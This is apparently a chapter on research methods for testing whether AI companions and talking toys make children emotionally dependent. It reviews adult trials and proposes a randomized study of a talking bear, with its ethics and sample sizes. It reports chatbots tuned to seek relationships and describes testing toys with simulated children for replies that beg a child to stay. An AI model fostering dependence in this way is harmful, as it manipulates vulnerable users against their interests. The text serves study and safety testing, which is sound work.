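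A trial can prove only the effects of what the researchers assigned. Fang and colleagues assigned people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. Beyond a daily minimum, people decided how long to talk, and average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, but because they chose their own amount of use, the trial can't show whether it caused these differences. To test whether longer use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign time limits at random.

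The trial's results on voice are also less clear than they look. Voice users were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But voice users generally spent longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who spends six minutes a day on text is therefore keener than most text users, while six minutes is about average for the engaging voice, so matching people on time partly undoes the random assignment. Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any rise during that week.

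Random assignment can give reassuring results too. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of three weeks with Replika on loneliness or social health. De Freitas reports that, four weeks after the trial, the control group's word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that AI companions are addictive by nature, but it is weaker evidence about the people most at risk, because participants were paid to use an app they hadn't chosen, and a group this small may contain few people who would become dependent.

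Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships, but they scored no better on a questionnaire about their social lives. Asking users or their parents how the AI has affected the user is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect.

The closest experiment with minors is *I am here for you*, in which 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 read two conversations about a problem at school. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised to be there for the student. In the other, it was supportive but reminded the student that AI has no feelings. The adolescents rated the warm chatbot as emotionally closer (3.62 vs. 2.83 out of 5) and more trustworthy (3.95 vs. 3.64). They also rated it more helpful, but that difference was not statistically significant. Of those who gave a preference or liked both equally, 67%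 preferred the warm chatbot and 14% preferred the other.

The experiment shows that a companion-like style can make a chatbot seem closer within minutes, but it can't show dependence. The two conversations also differed in several ways, so the promise to be there, the sympathy or the absence of reminders could each have made the chatbot seem closer. A trial of a talking toy should change as few of these features as possible between versions.

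When children are randomly assigned a talking bear or a silent one, some parents who receive the silent bear will buy their child a talking one, which makes the groups more alike. Researchers should still count these children in the group they were assigned to, because the families who switch are unlikely to be typical. An average can also hide a few badly affected children, so researchers need to decide beforehand how they will identify them.

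### Liking an AI less but missing it more

The most informative experiment so far on how a bond with an AI develops involved 2,028 UK adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one chatbot, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and encouraged a relationship. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which controls its manner more finely than written instructions do. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK politics.

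At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the month, however, people became sadder that each week's conversations had finished, and this sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. The typical chatbot released in 2025 was closer to that moderate setting than to either extreme.

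At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and that they could say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. 44% chose to say goodbye, although it took extra time and their pay was fixed. In a separate group who had used the AI in only one session, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. Much of the 44% may therefore reflect ordinary politeness. Researchers could offer children the same choice, but small children also say goodbye to objects, so the study would need to include an ordinary toy for comparison.

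Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the AI less over time but grew sadder when the conversations ended, a pattern seen in some addictions. They found it in 23% of participants, but this is less worrying than it sounds. Across the whole trial, about 68% of people grew sadder and 41% came to like the AI less, so about 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated.

The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm, relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who had personal conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a cold one, about one more did. But sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI, and people can be sad to lose something they are able to stop using. The warm versions had no measurable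 effect on emotional or social health over the month. The trial therefore shows that an AI's manner can strengthen adults' bond with it, but not that it makes them dependent.

### Taking the AI away for a while

A withdrawal test comes closer to measuring whether someone can stop. The best example is another study of adults, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The one-day comparison was a good choice because everyone had agreed to give up AI for some time, so people in the two groups had more similar reasons to expect a change.

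The people who went two weeks without AI became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Going without AI had no significant effect on their emotional state. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead.

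This looks like mild harm without dependence. Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% went the full two weeks without AI, so most could evidently stop. But the researchers paid them an $80 bonus for doing so, and admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who couldn't face stopping. A study of children could easily have the same flaw, because the parents of a child who screams for the bear every night may be the first to refuse a week without it. Researchers should record how many families refuse and why.

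Dropout rates also differed, at about 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group, whose members stood to receive a bonus of less than $6. This could distort the comparison if lonely people were more or less likely to leave than others. The researchers adjusted for missing answers and got similar results.

The difference in how much people socialised grew over the fortnight, so a one-week test with children might show whether they can stop using AI but miss part of any recovery. Two weeks after the test, people in the long-withdrawal group said they were using AI less than the others, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Researchers should therefore use logs rather than self-reports to find out whether a child goes back to old habits.

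No withdrawal study can fully separate the reasons a child might be upset at losing a toy. The child may be dependent on it, may love it, or may be upset that an adult took something that belonged to them. Every group should therefore give up its toy, including the group with silent bears. If children miss a silent bear as much as a talking one, they are probably not dependent on the conversation. Researchers also need to record any switch to another device, because a child who talks to a smart speaker instead hasn't stopped talking to an AI.

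### When a company takes it away

Sometimes a company ends access for everyone, a withdrawal that no researcher could ethically impose. Embodied, the maker of a talking robot for children called Moxie, announced in late 2024 that it was closing and that the robot would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s is more useful for research because it affected only some users.

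Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost the chat, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. Suppose that the 17-year-olds slept 7.0 hours a night before the change and 7.4 after it, while the 18-year-olds went from 6.9 to 7.1. The estimated effect is

(7.4 − 7.0) − (7.1 − 6.9) = 0.2 hours

or 12 minutes a night. A study of the 17-year-olds alone would have doubled the benefit to 24 minutes. The calculation assumes that without the ban both ages would have changed by the same amount, which is more believable if their sleep had been moving in step for several months beforehand.

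Researchers can't collect those earlier measurements afterward, so this design works only if a study was already running when the company acted. Parents' memories are a poor substitute. Families who talk to reporters or post videos after a closure are likely to be those with the most upset children, and children who moved on easily will be missing from these accounts.

Teenagers can also move to another chatbot or lie about their age. Many attempts to get round a ban would suggest that some users found it hard to stop, but they might also show that teenagers dislike bans. The comparison provides little evidence about younger children, who are far below the age limit. A closure like Moxie's affects younger children, but every owner loses the robot at the same time. The best available comparison would be families with a similar robot that still works, but they may differ in other ways.

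A child who could cope with a planned week without a robot can still be upset when it stops suddenly and permanently. Researchers would therefore also need to know whether the robot had been harming the child's sleep, play or friendships before it stopped.

### A plan for a talking toy

A good study of children aged four to seven would combine three of these designs by measuring children before they have the toy, randomly assigning them to one of the three versions, and later including a week without it. In the hypothetical plan below, all the families have already decided to buy a talking toy, and those not given the full version can swap for it at the end.

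| When | What happens | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | No toy yet | All outcomes; earlier use of AI; loneliness; any favourite blanket or teddy |
| Start | Each child receives one of the three versions | Who was assigned to what, and who refused |
| Weeks 2, 6 and 12 | The family uses the toy as it likes | All outcomes for seven days; usage logs |
| Week 13 | Half of each group lends the toy to the researchers for seven nights | All outcomes every day |
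| Week 14 | The halves swap | The same |
| Week 18 | Every child has had the toy back for at least three weeks | All outcomes for seven days; usage logs |

Measurements in week 2 will capture the early excitement, and those in week 12 should show how much of it remains. Splitting the withdrawal over two weeks lets researchers compare children without a toy in week 13 with children who still have the same version. Otherwise, the effect of a heatwave or a school trip could look like an effect of losing the toy.

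The study needs to measure four outcomes. **Time with people** is the number of minutes the child spends playing or talking with family and friends, recorded in an evening diary and, on school days, in a teacher's notes. **Comfort-seeking** is whom or what the child goes to first after each upset. **Sleep** is measured with a wrist sensor, because parents are often asleep when the child is awake. **Mood** is rated briefly each day by a parent and by a teacher who doesn't know which toy the child has.

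The researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, such as time with people at week 12 in the full-companion group compared with the silent-bear group. Four outcomes measured at three time points make 12 comparisons. If the toy had no effect and the comparisons were unrelated, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one was statistically significant.

They also have to decide in advance what would count as dependence in an individual child. The rule has to cover both harm and difficulty stopping ("Telling dependence from fondness"). For this study, it could be:

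1. At both week 6 and week 12, the child sleeps at least 30 minutes less a night than before the toy arrived, or spends at least a quarter less time with people.
2. During the week without the toy, the child is distressed about it on at least five of the seven days, and other comforts don't help for long.

These cut-offs are judgement calls, and a pilot study should test them. The table shows how the rule would separate dependence from three patterns that resemble it.

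| Pattern | Weeks 6 and 12 | Week without the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Fondness | Sleep and time with people are about the same as before | The child asks for the toy but soon finds something else to do |
| Attachment | Sleep and time with people are about the same, and the child goes to the toy when upset | Bedtimes are hard, but a parent or another toy can comfort the child |
| Displacement | The child sleeps less or spends less time with people | The child copes easily |
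| Dependence | The child sleeps less or spends less time with people | The child is distressed on most days, and little else helps |

Zhao and colleagues seem to have found displacement in adults. Displacement may deserve a response, such as a limit on bedtime use, but the family can probably make that change without much conflict.

Some children will meet both parts of the rule for reasons unrelated to AI. A new baby in the house, for example, can disrupt a child's sleep and make any loss more upsetting. The silent-bear group shows how often this happens. If 3% of children meet the rule in both the companion group and the silent-bear group, the researchers have no evidence that the AI is the cause. Every child who meets the rule should have a follow-up interview, whichever toy they had.

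### How many children the study needs

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *n* is the number of children in each group and *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For an effect of 0.3,

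*n* = 15.68 / 0.09 = 174.2

so each group needs 175 children. If 20% of families drop out, the researchers have to recruit 175 / 0.80, or 219, per group and 657 in all. If time with people has a standard deviation of an hour a day, an effect of 0.3 is 18 minutes.

This assumes a perfectly reliable measure. An unreliable one adds noise, which shrinks the effect that researchers can see to *d* × √reliability. Suppose that they used a measure with a reliability of .39, the highest correlation between children's first and last scores on the overlapping circles ("Measuring closeness and attachment by asking the child"). The visible effect would shrink from 0.3 to 0.19, and the number of children would rise to

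174.2 / .39 = 447

per group, or 559 with the same dropout. This figure is probably too pessimistic, because the correlation mixes error with real changes of feeling over two months. Repeating the measure after a few days would give a better idea of the error alone.

Measuring each child more often is usually cheaper than finding more children. If .39 were all down to error, and the errors on different days were unrelated, the average of four days' scores would have a reliability of

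(4 × .39) / (1 + 3 × .39) = .72

and the study would need about 243 children per group instead of 447. This is a good reason to use seven-day diaries.

The true effect may also be smaller than 0.3. Zhao and colleagues planned their study for an effect of that size but found an effect on loneliness of 0.10. They could detect it partly because they measured everyone several times. With one measurement per person, a study would need nearly 1,570 people per group to detect an effect that small, according to the formula.

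Testing whether a toy makes dependence more common would take a larger study. If 3% of children with the companion and 1% of those with the silent bear became dependent, researchers would need about 765 children in each group for 80% power. With 175 in each group, they would expect about five cases in one and two in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A study of 657 families can therefore show whether a talking toy shifts children's sleep or social life on average and describe the few children who seem dependent, but it is too small to estimate the rate of dependence reliably. If it found no clear difference in cases, a company could not treat that as proof that its toy is safe.

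### Creating a bond in order to break it

The most serious objection to this plan is that researchers would encourage a small child to love a toy and then take it away to see what happens. The child gains little and is too young to weigh the risks. But companies already sell these toys to families and can change or close them without warning, and nobody checks on the children when they do. A careful study could prevent more distress than it causes, but only if it adds as little as possible to what would have happened anyway.

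The plan therefore recruits families who were already going to buy a talking toy. The companion should also be no clingier than products already on sale. An extreme version is unnecessary, since Kirk and colleagues found that moderate warmth produced the most attachment. Each child goes without the toy for seven nights, knows when it will return, and gets it back. A promised return probably makes the week easier than a real loss, so the test will underestimate how upset a child would be if the company closed, but this is acceptable because no child has to lose the toy permanently.

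Parents give consent, but the child should also agree, which researchers call assent. The adolescents in *I am here for you* completed a form. A four-year-old needs a conversation with pictures, in which a researcher might say, "The bear will stay with us for seven sleeps, then come home", and a chance to explain the plan back. Researchers should ask again before the toy leaves, because a child who agreed in September, when the bear was new, may have grown attached to it by December. Hiding the bear or clinging to it counts as refusal, even if the child agreed earlier. Researchers should report refusals as findings, because leaving these children out would exclude some of those it is most important to identify.

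Recordings need particular care because a talking toy can't work without listening. Before the first conversation, parents should know what the toy stores, who can hear the recordings and whether the company keeps a copy. Guingrich and Graziano asked for people's chat records only at the end, so that expecting a reader wouldn't change what people wrote. With children, researchers should ask at the start and again at the end, when the family has a better idea of what the recordings contain. Most of this study needs only the times and lengths of conversations.

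Researchers should write down the rules for stopping before any toy arrives. They return the toy to the child's home the same day if a parent or child asks for it, if the child refuses food or if the child sleeps very badly two nights in a row. They count an early return because of distress as difficulty stopping, not as dropout. Kirk and colleagues gave their adult participants a button to report harm and end the session, and people used it only for technical problems. A four-year-old can't be expected to use such a button, so parents need a number to call at bedtime. An independent group should also review the results after week 6 and stop the study if one version is clearly doing harm. The group should require much stronger evidence than usual, perhaps a p-value below .001, because repeated checks make it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for harm.

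While the bear is away, adults must not tell the child that it is ill or on holiday. At the end of the study, someone the child knows should explain that the bear is a machine that makes up its words, that it was not sad while it was away and that the researchers wanted to see how children got on without it. In the Dutch experiment with the robot Nao, children who were told the truth about the robot trusted it less but felt nearly as close to it. Honesty is therefore unlikely to spoil the toy, but it won't end the child's attachment either, so the family should be able to keep the bear. If the results show harm, the researchers can offer to switch off the bear's speech so that the child can keep it as an ordinary soft toy.

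### Testing the toy with simulated children

Researchers can find some risks before any child uses an AI toy. They can have a language model play a five-year-old who says she is sad, wants to go to bed or has a secret, then count how often the toy suggests telling a parent and how often it begs her to stay. They can run thousands of these conversations, whereas no ethics committee would let them look for harmful replies by testing the toy on thousands of real children. If the toy says something harmful in one conversation in 1,000, a run of 3,000 has a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

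Simulated users can also show whether the versions in a trial will stay different. Kirk and colleagues had simulated users ask the chatbot, halfway through a conversation, to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models given only written instructions about their manner shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while versions with adjusted internal activity hardly changed. If a toy bear is only instructed to be less of a friend, a child who keeps asking may get it to act like a close friend, and the two groups with talking bears would then have much the same toy.

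In *DINOCOMPANION*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) built a test from recordings of 128 children aged 2 to 10 with their caregivers. It scores AI models on ten skills, such as comforting a child and encouraging them to explore. The researchers' own model scored highest, at 57%. Such a score measures how well a product's replies match the judgement of child development specialists. The children in the recordings never heard those replies, so the score can't show whether a child would find them comforting or come to rely on them.

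A simulated child can't show whether a toy causes unhealthy dependence, because it can't lie awake thinking about the toy or neglect its friends. It also doesn't mumble or wander off as real children do. If a toy begs a simulated child to stay, the company should fix it before selling it. But even if the toy behaves perfectly in simulation, researchers still need to find out what happens when a real child takes it home for three months.
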